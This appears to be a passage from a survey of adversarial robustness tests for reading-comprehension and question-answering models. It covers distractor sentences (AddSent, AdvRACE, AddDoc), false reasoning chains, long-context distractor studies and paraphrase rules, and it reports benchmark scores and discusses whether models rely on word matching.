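Difficulty could still explain part of the difference. A question that copies the passage's wording is easier for any reader, and a long question usually has more conditions to check. Comparing only questions that the model answered correctly before the edit reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since the model may have scored the right answer only slightly above a wrong one on the harder questions.

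*Did the Model Understand the Question?* provides more direct evidence from a later model, which had an F1 of 84.6 on SQuAD. The researchers took 1,000 AddSent cases that the model had answered correctly before the edit and used integrated gradients to estimate how much each question word contributed to the model's confidence in its answer. The added sentence fooled the model in 508 of these cases. It failed to fool the model 63% of the time when it lacked a noun or adjective from the question that the model had relied on heavily, and 40% of the time otherwise.

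The model was thus matching words, but it gave some far more weight than others. In a question about "Super Bowl XXIV", the word "Super" carried little weight, and a sentence about "Champ Bowl XXV" fooled the model. In a question about Victoria's economic rank in Australia, "Australia" carried a lot of weight, and a sentence about Adelaide's rank in New Zealand did not fool it. When the researchers put "Australia" back into the distractor, the model answered incorrectly. They report five cases like this, but in three they also moved the distractor to the start of the passage, so the restored word may not be the only cause of the error.

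AddCommon is harder to explain by word matching. Its distractors don't deliberately include words from the question, yet they lowered the average F1 to 46.1, nearly as far as AddOneSent did. Something besides word matching must cause part of the drop, and tests of whether distractors transfer between models suggest what it is. AddAny text tuned against the single Match-LSTM model reduced that model's F1 to 7.6 but left the other three between 54 and 61. AddSent sentences chosen against the same model left the other three between 33 and 40, close to their scores on sentences chosen against each of them (29 to 34). AddAny therefore seems to exploit the quirks of one trained network, while AddSent exploits a weakness that the networks share. This makes AddSent's F1 of 31.3 more informative about shortcuts than AddAny's 6.7.

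The shared weakness may come from SQuAD itself. Its passages seldom contain two plausible answers to the same question, so a model in training rarely has to compare candidates and reject one. *Towards Robust Extractive Question Answering Models* (2024) tested this idea by adding synthetic extra answers to the training data, and concluded that they were a key factor in making models more robust to adversarial attacks. This account is compatible with word matching, since it explains why a model could learn to match words and never have to unlearn it. It also implies that the failure may be due more to the training data than to limits on what the network can learn.

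### AdvRACE: the same idea in multiple-choice exams

*Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models* (Si, Yang et al., 2021) extended the method to RACE, the dataset of English exams. Its benchmark, AdvRACE, contains four edited versions of a test set of 4,934 questions, all with the same gold answers. Two of the edits replace the wrong options (distractors).

- **AddSent** inserts two sentences at random places in the passage. Each joins an altered form of the question to one of the original wrong options. In one story, Everett tries to persuade Mr. Hanson to provide money for a skateboard park. An added sentence reads "Larkin was trying to dissuade Mr. Lyons to beautify the neighbourhood", and beautifying the neighbourhood is a wrong option.
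- **CharSwap** swaps two neighbouring letters inside important words, so that "persuade" becomes "perusade". It alters the question's main words and the passage words that also occur in the question or options, 7.1% of all words.
- **Distractor Extraction** replaces the wrong options with phrases from the passage. To find tempting ones, Si and colleagues inserted the right answers into training passages and taught a model to locate them. They then ran this model on test passages without inserting the answer, and used the phrases it picked instead.
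- **Distractor Generation** replaces the wrong options with new ones that a language model writes from the passage and question.

They tested BERT and three of its successors, all trained on the ordinary RACE data. The table gives accuracy in percent. The human figures come from samples of 50 questions.

| Test set | BERT | XLNet | RoBERTa | ALBERT | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.5 | 79.9 | 83.7 | 86.0 | 100 |
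| AddSent | 25.5 | 54.1 | 62.3 | 69.2 | 89.8 |
| CharSwap | 48.8 | 63.4 | 69.4 | 73.0 | 94.0 |
| Distractor Extraction | 32.9 | 44.0 | 48.8 | 52.0 | 95.9 |
| Distractor Generation | 56.3 | 64.7 | 68.9 | 70.9 | 93.9 |

AddSent reduced BERT's accuracy to the level of guessing, but the three stronger models lost the most accuracy under extraction. After extraction, every wrong option matches the passage word for word, while the right one usually doesn't, so a model that picks the closest match will nearly always be wrong. Si and colleagues also attribute the result to text matching.

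An extracted option can also be a reasonable answer, though. In one passage, a boy comes home crying with "zeroes" on his Chinese spelling test. The gold answer for why he was in tears is that he failed the Chinese exam, and a model lost the point for choosing the zeroes on the spelling test. To catch such cases, human annotators checked samples of 50 questions and could mark a question as unanswerable, for instance because several options were correct. They accepted at least 98% of each sample, but with so few questions, the true share of invalid ones could easily be 5%. Even that would be far too small to explain a fall of 34 points.

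The cause of the CharSwap losses is less clear. Misspellings break exact matches between question and passage, as a test of word matching should, but they also turn familiar words into strings that are rare in the model's training data. Those unfamiliar strings alone could lower the score of a model that doesn't rely on word matching.

Si and colleagues discarded two further edits. The first was a word-replacement attack tuned against RoBERTa, which lost 13 points, while the other models lost only 4 to 6. AddAny's strings similarly had little effect on models they were not written for. The second was automatic paraphrasing of the passage. Annotators judged 15 of 50 questions unanswerable, mostly because the paraphrase had lost key information.

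### Results for newer models

Later models trained on SQuAD do much better on the original distractors. *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* (2023) reports F1 scores of 65.7 on AddSent and 74.3 on AddOneSent for the smaller version of BERT, and 86.5 and 89.1 for DeBERTa-large, a more recent model of the same family. In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) used targeted training to bring another such model to an EM of 89.89 on AddSent. Jia and Liang, however, had found that retraining BiDAF on AddSent examples mostly taught it the quirks of the test.

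These scores may not be comparable with those from 2017. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for 'Adversarial Examples for SQuAD'* lists 3,560 items for AddSent and 1,787 for AddOneSent, but the original test had 1,000 questions. Averaging over all 3,560 items is more lenient than counting only the worst answer to each question. AddOneSent adds only one sentence per question, so its extra 787 items suggest that the file also includes unedited passages, which would raise the average further.

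DeBERTa does much worse on a different version of the test. *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023) used AddSentDiverse, in which a software toolkit adds the distractors automatically for more than 9,000 SQuAD questions. DeBERTa's F1 fell from 93.7 to 46.4, and BERT's from 87.1 to 32.5. GPT-3.5, a large language model that was given one worked example in its prompt instead of being trained on the whole dataset, fell from 88.2 to 70.8. Some of the automatic distractors may be invalid, but all three models were tested on the same ones. GPT-3.5's smaller drop fits the idea that training on SQuAD encourages the shortcut, but GPT-3.5 is also a far larger model, so the comparison can't show whether the training is responsible.

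*MORABLES* (2025) used multiple-choice questions to test whether models could pick the moral of a fable after edits to the story. Changing the characters had little effect. Inserting tautologies hurt accuracy more, because the models often chose them as the moral. Combining several edits lowered accuracy by up to 12.3% for GPT-4o, from a baseline of 84.0%, and by up to 10.5% for Llama 3.3 70B.

Sentences aimed at a particular wrong answer still greatly reduce models' accuracy. In *EXCISE*, Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) added one irrelevant sentence to four-option medical exam questions that describe a patient. Adding "The patient's aunt mentioned that her parrot has teardrop-shaped feathers" moved one model's answer from smudge cells to teardrop cells. A large open model wrote eight candidate sentences for each wrong option, and Hong and colleagues kept the one that most misled that same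 model. Nine other open models lost 19 to 32 percentage points on the resulting questions, compared with 7 to 13 on an older set of similar distractors that were not selected this way. Two doctoral students checked 100 of the questions, and neither thought any added sentence changed the correct answer.

Hong and colleagues also ran a control that AddSent lacks. For four models with an average accuracy of about 65% on the unedited questions, a sentence hinting at a wrong option lowered accuracy to 40.8%, and one hinting at the right option raised it to 78.5%. When they blocked the models' attention to the sentence, accuracy returned to about 65% in both cases. The models were therefore using the irrelevant sentence as a clue, so confusion from extra text alone cannot explain the loss. The clue here is a link to an answer option rather than overlap with the question, and the exam also requires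 medical knowledge. Step-by-step reasoning helped only partly, reducing Qwen3-8B's loss from 30 points to 21. A reasoning trace from another model included a statement that the parrot was a red herring, but the model then used it as a clue anyway.

Searching for additions that make a particular model fail can lower accuracy more, as it did in 2017. *Breaking Focus* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to add irrelevant text to multiple-choice questions, and kept extending the most promising additions until the model under test failed. The additions were coherent, unlike AddAny's gibberish. Accuracy fell by about 45% on average across models that included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But because the method first filters out questions that look hard to disrupt and then searches for failures, this figure doesn't show how often an ordinary irrelevant sentence misleads a model.

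Distractors with changed names fooled models in 2017 but seem to be less of a problem now. In 75 of the 100 BiDAF failures that Jia and Liang examined by hand, the distractor used a different name from the one in the question. Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, gave five open models several short chains of events and a question about one of them. Making the other chains more similar in content did not lower accuracy, because the names in the question still identified the right chain. The same kind of change lowered accuracy on maths and analogy problems, where the similar material suggested a wrong operation or rule. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026), Claude answered every question correctly when the distractors used names almost identical to the right one, and GPT-4.1 answered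 98.3% correctly. Distractors in the same format as the true evidence, but with quite different names, did more harm. Passing a test based on names does not rule out word matching, because a model could pass by looking for the exact name in the question.

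## Misleading documents and long contexts given to large language models

Multi-hop questions are meant to make the reader link several facts, with one hop for each. If a question refers to a man only as the father of a certain footballer, the reader has to learn who he is from one document and then find the answer in another. One document was often enough to answer these questions, although their designers had expected them to require more than word matching. To test whether models were taking this shortcut, researchers began adding whole documents instead of single sentences.

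### When one document gives away the answer

HotpotQA, a dataset of 113,000 questions, supplies ten Wikipedia documents with each question. Two contain the facts needed for the answer, and the other eight are distractors that a search program picked for their similarity to the question. One question asks what the IFFHS, a football statistics body, voted Kasper Schmeichel's father in 1992. A model is meant to find that his father is Peter Schmeichel, and then that the IFFHS voted Peter the World's Best Goalkeeper. But no distractor mentions anyone else who won an IFFHS vote in 1992, so a model can find the answer just by matching the words "voted", "IFFHS" and "1992". *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts* (Jiang and Bansal, 2019) found this kind of shortcut in 26 of 50 randomly chosen questions that link two documents.

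Their method, AddDoc, adds documents in which the same words lead to a wrong answer. Another question asks where a company that once employed the singer Sachin Warrier has its headquarters. According to one document, Warrier worked for Tata Consultancy Services. According to another, that company's headquarters are in Mumbai. AddDoc builds a distractor in four steps:

1. Copy the document that contains the answer.
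2. Replace the answer with a similar word. "Mumbai" becomes "Delhi".
3. Replace the name that links the two documents with a random title from elsewhere in the dataset. "Tata Consultancy Services" becomes "Valencia Street Circuit". Without this step, the copy would place Warrier's employer in Delhi and contradict the gold answer.
4. Add a real document with the same title as the fake one. Otherwise, a model could learn to ignore any document whose title appears nowhere else.

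Each new document replaces one of the original distractors, so the total stays the same. With four fake documents for each document that contained the answer, the exact-match (EM) score of a strong model of the time fell from 42.3 to 26.7. In 96.3% of the failures, the wrong answer included text from a fake document. Jiang and Bansal used EM because F1 gives too much credit to wrong answers here. For example, "World's Best Defender" would get an F1 of 0.67 against the gold answer "World's Best Goalkeeper".

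They found no contradictions with the gold answer in 50 examples, but did not measure how well people answered the edited questions. A training experiment supports their view that the model was skipping the first fact. When they also trained it to mark the sentences that supported its answer, its ordinary score barely changed (43.1), but its score with fake documents rose to 34.0.

AddDoc cannot make every question require a second document. For example, one question asks who produced Jennifer Kent's debut film as a director, and a single document names the film, its director and its producers. A distractor would have to contradict that document to make a reader use a second one.

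### Language models ignore AddDoc but follow false chains

Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024), in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave AddDoc examples to three open language models that had no special training on HotpotQA. The fake documents had almost no effect on F1, which rose from 50.3 to 51.7 for Llama-2-13B and from 53.9 to 54.6 for Llama-2-70B, and stayed at 58.0 for Mixtral.

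The models still took shortcuts, though. Llama-2-13B had an F1 of 44.2 on questions whose linking document was missing, compared with 68.7 on a separate set with no documents missing. When Bhuiya and colleagues split questions into their two parts, the model got at least one part wrong for about a fifth of the questions it had answered correctly. For earlier models trained on HotpotQA, the share was close to half.

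When a language model answers from the wrong document, there are at least three possible causes, and they predict different results:

- Attraction to similar wording. A distractor should do more harm the more it resembles the question, whether or not it connects to any other document.
- An incomplete chain of reasoning. The model skips a step, or accepts a document without checking that it meets every condition in the question. Distractors that together form a full alternative chain should do the most harm.
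- Trouble finding the evidence in a long input. Irrelevant text should do about as much harm as related text of the same length.

Bhuiya and colleagues designed their test around the second of these causes. They took questions that people had already split into two parts, changed one descriptive detail in a part, and had GPT-4 write a pair of paragraphs that answered the altered parts. One question asks how many people fit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, played their home games. According to the true documents, the arena is the Androscoggin Bank Colisée, which has 3,677 seats. After "home" was changed to "playoff", GPT-4 wrote one paragraph that places the playoff games at the Maple Leaf Arena and another in which that arena holds 4,500 spectators. These false paragraphs also lead to a complete answer, but a reader would accept it only by overlooking the word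 "home" in the question.

The fake paragraphs replaced some of HotpotQA's own distractors, so the input did not get longer. The table gives F1 scores. Bhuiya and colleagues trained Longformer, an older type of model, on HotpotQA, and they tested GPT-4 on only 250 questions.

| Model | Original distractors | With false chains |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 45.8 | 33.8 |
| Llama-2-70B | 67.7 | 53.2 |
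| Mixtral | 68.1 | 48.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 77.2 | 52.7 |
| Longformer | 82.1 | 62.2 |
| GPT-4, two fake paragraphs | 87.1 | 79.9 |
| GPT-4, four fake paragraphs | 91.1 | 77.0 |

These paragraphs also share most of the question's words, so word matching could also explain the drop. In some examples, all the fake paragraphs answered only the second part of the question, so they resembled the paragraph with the gold answer but left the false chain without its first link. All four language models lost less F1 on these examples than on the rest. GPT-3.5, for instance, lost 16.1 points on these and 24.4 on the rest. Longformer lost more on these, 23.7 points compared with 19.9. The language models' results therefore fit an incomplete check of the chain better than word matching, while Longformer's fit word matching better. However, the two groups contain different questions, and GPT-3.5 did slightly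 worse when the fake paragraphs were unconnected than when they formed a chain.

Bhuiya and colleagues checked for contradictions by hand. They found none in 100 examples that changed a name, and discarded 13 of the 132 that changed an ordinary word. They also asked five people to answer 49 questions, showing them only the relevant lines. On average, each person got 70.6% right. Combining their answers raised this to 84.6%, and at least one person was right on 95.9% of the questions. Bhuiya and colleagues conclude that the false chains are not a problem for people. But nobody answered the questions without the fake lines, so the study cannot show how much those lines affected people's accuracy.

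### CRiT-QA: fictional facts and a trap at every step

Language models can sometimes answer a multi-hop question from memory without using any document. In *CRiT-QA*, Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026) tried to prevent both this and shortcuts. They started from MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions link two to four facts, and had a language model replace the facts in the supporting paragraphs with fictional ones. The model also wrote extra paragraphs for false chains of facts, one branching off at each step of the true chain.

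One MuSiQue question asks in which county the racing driver Mark Dismore was born. He was born in Greenfield, which is in Hancock County. In an invented example of the design, the rewritten paragraphs give his birthplace as Larnwick, in Ostrell County. A false chain that branches off at the first step has him attend school in Pellbury, in Tarn County. One that branches off at the second step describes a road from Larnwick to Quenby County. All three answers are counties, so a model cannot find the right one by matching the answer type, and knowing where the real Dismore was born does not help.

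Yun and colleagues tested ten models. Gemini-2.5-Pro did best, with exact-match scores of 44.3 on CRiT-QA and 59.1 on MuSiQue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 40.3 and 54.9, and GPT-4o scored 39.6 and 47.7.

Most of that gap comes from replacing the facts, not from the false chains added as distractors. Yun and colleagues scored two models on the fictional paragraphs alone, which tests whether a model follows passages that contradict what it has memorised. Gemini-2.5-Pro fell from 59.1 with the original evidence to 50.9 with the fictional evidence, and to 47.7 once they added the distractors. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, fell from 35.0 to 24.8 and then to 19.3. The paper's main results give Gemini-2.5-Pro 44.3 instead of 47.7 for the full test, so the distractors lowered its score by between three and seven points. With no documents at all, both models scored 0, as expected if the new answers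 are fictional.

Scores also fell as the chains got longer. GPT-4o had an F1 of 52.8 on two-step questions and 36.5 on four-step questions. But four-step questions also come with four false chains instead of two, so longer reasoning may not have caused the drop. Yun and colleagues report no human check of the generated passages. If the language model sometimes wrote a supposedly false chain that led to a valid answer, some answers marked wrong would be correct.

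### Related text against irrelevant text

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the content of added text matters or mainly its length. The study used seven reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Its benchmark covers eleven datasets, most of which test something other than reading comprehension. Each question appears in four versions: alone, with random documents, with a random chat history, and with closely related distractors. For the document-based datasets, including MuSiQue, the related distractors came with the original data.

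In one example, the question is who has won the Grammy award for album of the year most often. The added text opens with an online discussion headed by the claim that Taylor Swift now has the most wins, with four. The discussion repeats the question's words almost exactly and gives a famous name, but a passage further down credits the sound engineer Serban Ghenea with five wins.

The table gives the MuSiQue results in percent. Lee and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and gave credit if any of them was right, so scores would usually be lower with a single answer.

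| Model | No distractors | Random documents | Related distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 82.0 | 73.7 | 45.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 67.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 75.0 | 64.0 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.0 | 68.0 | 16.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 60.0 | 45.0 | 8.1 |

Related distractors harmed every model more than random documents did, and for five of the seven the difference was very large. DeepSeek-R1 did nearly as badly with random documents as with related ones. On MultihopRAG, another dataset of linked facts, it did worse with random documents (41.0) than with related ones (63.3). Gemini-2.5-Pro was the best model without distractors but the fourth best with related ones.

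The paper's most dramatic figure, an 80% drop, is less informative. It is the drop in one small model's harmonic mean over all eleven datasets, and a harmonic mean depends heavily on the lowest score, here 0.8% on a test of tool use. The arithmetic mean of the same scores falls by about 45%.

Lee and colleagues also mixed types of distractor while keeping the total length constant. The mixtures did more harm than any single type, especially when they contained related text, so length cannot explain the difference. Across their datasets, accuracy fell and the models' reasoning grew longer as distractors became more similar to the question. Longer distractors did not lengthen the reasoning. The models therefore seem to reason more about text that looks relevant, although questions with similar distractors may also be harder in other ways.

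Lee and colleagues used a language model to check that their distractors were valid. Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) used stricter controls in *MUDDLE* and found much smaller effects. For each of 270 questions about a long document, such as a financial report or product manual, they added two or four other documents of 10 to 40 pages each. Related documents shared the source's topic, and people checked that they did not contain the answer. Random documents were the related documents of other questions, so the two sets had similar lengths and origins.

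Given only the source document, gpt-5-mini answered 76.3% of the questions correctly. Adding four random documents reduced this to 74.8%, and adding four related ones reduced it to 70.7%. Across both amounts of added text, the gap between related and random documents was statistically significant. The other two models showed no consistent pattern. With four added documents, gemini-3.5-flash did slightly better when they were related than when they were random (72.6% against 71.1%), while grok-4.3 did slightly worse (68.2% against 70.7%).

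These losses are much smaller than the fifty points that Gemini-2.5-Pro lost on MuSiQue. Newer models may explain part of the difference, but the distractors also differ. A manual for a similar product is on the right topic but may not offer a tempting answer to the question. MUDDLE's questions also need only one document, so a model doesn't have to link facts across documents. The most important factor seems to be whether a distractor supplies a plausible answer.

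A few distractors of this kind may be enough to hurt performance. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) kept the passage with the answer in every input and varied how much of the remaining text was closely related to the question. In most settings, the first 10% of related text caused a disproportionate share of the drop in performance. Removing most of the misleading passages from a long input may therefore help less than expected.

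### Word overlap and length

NoLiMa, short for "no literal matching", changes the wording of the evidence, whereas most distractor tests change the documents that don't contain the answer. It hides one sentence in a long text and asks a question that shares almost no key words with that sentence. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the sentence is "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" and the question is which character has been to Dresden. Searching the text for "Dresden" finds nothing, so the model has to know that the opera house is there.

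*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) gives the percentage accuracy of two small open models on NoLiMa and an ordinary question-answering task. Input length is in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes.

| Model | Task | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 86.4 | 77.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | NoLiMa | 36.7 | 17.2 |
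| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary | 85.2 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | NoLiMa | 30.6 | 4.0 |

Missing knowledge about opera houses could explain the gap at 4,000 tokens. It explains the effect of length less well, because the task requires the same knowledge at every length. As the text grew, both models lost about 11% of their score on the ordinary task, but Qwen2.5-7B lost about half of its NoLiMa score and Qwen3-4B nearly all of it. Matching words appear to help these models find evidence in long texts, and without them the models often fail to find it. But the two tasks differ in more than word overlap, and larger models may depend on it less.

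NoLiMa also allows a test in which the evidence stays fixed and only the distractors change. *UNREAL* (2026) always included the passage with the answer and filled the rest of the text with either passages that a search retrieved for the question or random ones. Retrieved passages lowered the score more than the same number of random passages, and the gap widened as the number grew. Neither length nor missing evidence can explain this difference. But a search picks passages that resemble the question in both topic and wording, so the result does not isolate the effect of shared words.

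*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* comes closer to isolating them. All its inputs were about 20,000 tokens long, and the evidence appeared equally often at the beginning, middle and end. Distractors with nearly the right name did less harm than those that shared only the evidence's format, so more overlap did not mean more harm, at least for names.

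Length itself still matters. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) found that irrelevant documents lowered the accuracy of very small models even on questions whose answers were in their training data. The loss depended on the number of documents and the position of the one containing the answer. Researchers disagree about why long inputs are hard. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) uses a version of NoLiMa in which models must also cite the sentences that support their answers, and attributes the difficulty to finding the evidence. According to *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), longer inputs lower performance even when the model has found the evidence. Both explanations could be correct, but for different models or tasks.

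### Models from 2026 on linked facts

The false chains that lowered GPT-4's score by up to 14 points in 2024 are no longer a serious obstacle. *REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gave 300 questions from Bhuiya and colleagues' test to DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. The models averaged 87.8% accuracy, compared with 81.2% on a different sample of ordinary HotpotQA questions.

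Tao and colleagues then checked whether the models needed all the evidence to get these answers. They deleted the text for one required fact at a time and asked the same question again. For each question that a model had answered correctly with the full text, they calculated the share of deletions that made the model fail. If a question needs two facts and the model fails without one but not without the other, the share is 1/2. The average over all such questions is the Behavioral Necessity Rate, which would be 100% for a model that always needed every fact.

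The average rate for the three models was 16.6% on HotpotQA, 27.4% on MuSiQue and 48.9% on Bhuiya and colleagues' test. Even on that last test, the models still gave the right answer after about half of the deletions. Deleting the same amount of irrelevant text hardly changed their accuracy. Removing a required fact is a label-changing edit if the remaining text no longer supports an answer, so a model that keeps its answer is overstable in the sense used earlier. It may have remembered the answer, guessed it from the remaining documents, or found a shorter route to it that the dataset's builders had missed.

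To block these shortcuts, Tao and colleagues rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions with new names and a complete false chain for every step. In their example, a manuscript by Evan Hale's son is now at the Harbor Museum, and one by his nephew is at the West Museum. Both chains end at a museum, so the reader has to notice which relative the question is about. Two people checked a sample of the rebuilt questions.

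The three models answered between 68.5% and 83.5% of these questions correctly, compared with an average of 87.4% on the originals. Their necessity rate rose to between 93.9% and 95.0%, so when they were right, they had nearly always needed every fact. When they were wrong, between 64% and 70% of their answers exactly matched the end of one of the planned false chains. A model that sometimes fails to check a link would be expected to make such errors. Trouble finding the evidence would not by itself make those wrong answers more likely than others. Similar wording could still contribute, because a false chain about a nephew shares most of its words with the true one about a son.

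Models differ more on long inputs. Tao and colleagues applied the same method to 216 questions with inputs of about 11,000 to 575,000 tokens and tested 16 models. The best and worst models were 13.9 percentage points apart on the original multiple-choice questions and 59.2 points apart on the rebuilt ones.

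## Rewording the question or passage without changing the answer

Rewording a question or passage keeps its meaning and, unlike adding a distractor, normally doesn't give the model a new wrong answer to choose. A model that relies on matching words can still fail, because the new wording may share fewer words with the sentence that contains the answer. It can also fail for other reasons, such as a phrase that was rare in its training data. How much a reworded example reveals about shortcuts therefore depends on which words the designer changes.

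### Search-and-replace rules for questions

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, looked for tiny rewordings that make a model give up a correct answer. One of their rules contracts "is" after "what", "who" or "whom", so that "Who is" becomes "Who's". Their method has four steps:

1. **Paraphrase.** A program translates each question into another language and back. It scores a paraphrase *x*′ of a question *x* as min(1, P(*x*′|*x*) / P(*x*|*x*)), which compares the probability of getting the paraphrase with the probability of getting the original question back. It keeps paraphrases above a threshold based on human judgements.
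2. **Test.** The program runs the model on the paraphrases and records those that turn a right answer into a wrong one.
3. **Generalise.** It turns each change into candidate rules, some narrow ("What color" becomes "Which color") and some broad ("What" becomes "Which" before any noun). It drops a rule unless at least 90% of the resulting questions count as equivalent.
4. **Select.** It picks a small set of rules that together cause many mistakes on different questions. A person then rejects any rule that changes the meaning.

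The table shows four rules for BiDAF. The last column gives the share of its correct answers that each rule turned wrong.

| Rule | Reworded question | Answer before | Answer after | Turned wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is" contracted after "what", "who" or "whom" | What's the oncorhynchus also called? | chum salmon | keta | 1% |
| "?" becomes "??" | How long is the Rhine?? | 1,230 km | more than 1,050,000 | 3% |
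| "What" becomes "Which" before a noun | Which resource was mined in the Newcastle area? | coal | wool | 1% |
| "What" becomes "So what" before a verb | So what is a new trend in teaching? | Co-teaching | educational institutions | 2% |

These errors clearly show oversensitivity, but they reveal little about word matching, because a second question mark does not make any sentence in the passage match the question better or worse. Unfamiliar phrasing is a more likely cause. Ribeiro and colleagues found a similar weakness in a model that answers questions about images, and traced its errors on "which" questions to the absence of such questions from its training data.

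The percentages also overstate the net harm. The program chose rules because they caused many mistakes on the same data, and the count leaves out wrong answers that a rule corrected. The human studies of the method covered image questions and film reviews, not reading comprehension. For the image questions, experts accepted an average of only about 9 of 20 proposed rules as preserving the meaning.

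### Ordinary and steered paraphrases

A designer can test whether a model relies on word matching by paraphrasing a question in words that favour a particular wrong answer. Gan and Ng (2019) compared such paraphrases with ordinary ones in *Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing*.

For the ordinary set, a neural network reworded SQuAD questions using suggestions from a database of paraphrases. Two annotators rated each of 3,000 results, and Gan and Ng kept only questions that both agreed had the same meaning as the original, which left 1,062. In one question about a law of thermodynamics, "associated with" became "related to", and a model's answer changed from "Second law of thermodynamics" to "nonconservative forces".

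The 56 steered paraphrases were written by hand. Each rewords the question using words that appear in the passage near a wrong candidate of the same type as the gold answer. For example, one passage says that Doctor Who instalments "have been televised since 1963" and that the series was filmed for HDTV starting with a 2009 special. The original question was "In what year did Doctor Who begin being shown in HDTV?" The steered version was "Since what year has Doctor Who been televised in HDTV?" The correct answer is still 2009, but the model switched to 1963.

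The table gives F1 scores. DrQA is another neural network from the same period as BiDAF.

| Model | Ordinary set: original | Ordinary set: reworded | Steered set: original | Steered set: reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.78 | 87.63 | 89.31 | 63.18 |
| DrQA | 76.25 | 74.25 | 81.02 | 48.94 |
| BiDAF | 76.85 | 73.51 | 81.55 | 38.30 |

The steered set is the better test of word matching, as a count of shared words shows. In the text that Gan and Ng quote, the original Doctor Who question shares two words with the statement about 1963 ("Doctor" and "Who") and two with the sentence about 2009 ("in" and "HDTV"). The steered version shares five words with the statement about 1963, adding "since", "been" and "televised", and still only two with the sentence about 2009. If a model relies on word matching, we can therefore predict both that it will fail and which wrong answer it will give.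 The steered paraphrases work much like Jia and Liang's distractors, except that the rival answer was already in the passage. An ordinary paraphrase need not favour any wrong answer, so a model can rely entirely on matching and still pass, as the word matcher did on the reworded question about the Oslo clinic.

The evidence comes from a small test of 56 questions, on which BERT's exact-match answers fell from 46 to 32. Gan and Ng chose questions whose passages had a suitable rival answer, so the result does not show how often people's own phrasing would mislead a model. The steered questions also differ more from the originals than the ordinary paraphrases do, and heavier rewriting may itself make a question harder to follow. Testing equally heavy rewrites that used words near the right answer would have separated the two effects. Gan and Ng also did not report how many of the wrong answers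 were the planned ones, a figure that made Jia and Liang's result more convincing. Still, a loss of 26 to 43 points, compared with 2 to 3 for ordinary paraphrases, is hard to explain without word matching.

Designers can also weaken the match between question and passage by editing the passage. In *Evaluating Neural Machine Comprehension Model Robustness to Noisy Inputs and Adversarial Attacks*, Wu, Arendt and Volkova (2020) first paraphrased only the sentences that did not contain the answer, which caused few extra errors. They then deleted the passage's words one at a time to find the five that most affected the model's confidence, many of which were also in the question. A program then paraphrased the text without using those words. This lowered F1 from 89.96 to 84.55 on 1,000 SQuAD questions.

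That drop is consistent with the model matching words, but some of the paraphrases removed information as well as changing the wording. One question asks who led the Broncos with 105 receptions. The paraphrased passage no longer mentions the 105 receptions, so the model's change of answer from Demaryius Thomas to Emmanuel Sanders is not clear evidence of a shortcut.

### Reworded questions for language models

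Recent paraphrase tests of large language models mostly use questions without a passage, so they measure sensitivity to wording but not reading. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models reworded factual and mathematical questions. People checked about 1,250 pairs and judged that 92% to 98% had the same meaning, depending on the dataset. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5%. But for up to 23% of questions, the result for the original wording differed from the most common result across all the wordings. As in the edited logic puzzles, many gains and losses cancelled out in the average.

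*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger effects for eight open models. Phi-4 solved 93.4% of a set of school maths problems as originally written, but only 38.2% of them in every wording. The second figure depends heavily on the number of wordings, which averaged about 20 per problem across the study. A model with an independent 4% chance of failing each of 20 wordings would get all 20 right only about 44% of the time (0.96²⁰). Thakur and colleagues also changed more than the phrasing, for example by splitting a problem into several questions, and relied on a language model to check that the answer stayed the same.

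Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 34 models on six datasets, including RACE, which is drawn from English exams. They had a language model write five paraphrases of each question. Most models scored lower on the paraphrases, though their ranking barely changed. Answers varied most on RACE. However, the prompt printed in the paper has places for a question and its options but none for a passage, and the best model scored only 74% on RACE, well below the 86% that the much older ALBERT reached in the AdvRACE experiments. The models may have been guessing without the text, which could explain their unstable answers.

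### Passages from later versions of Wikipedia

Many reading-comprehension passages come from Wikipedia, whose editors have gone on changing them. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, used these changes to test models on edits that nobody had designed to fool them. Their program works as follows:

1. Download the full revision history of each article used in a dataset's development set.
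2. Compare each version of the article with the next, and collect paragraphs that an editor modified. Both versions of the paragraph must be longer than 500 characters.
3. Find the dataset's passages among the earlier versions and replace each with the version that followed. If a passage has several matches, choose one at random.
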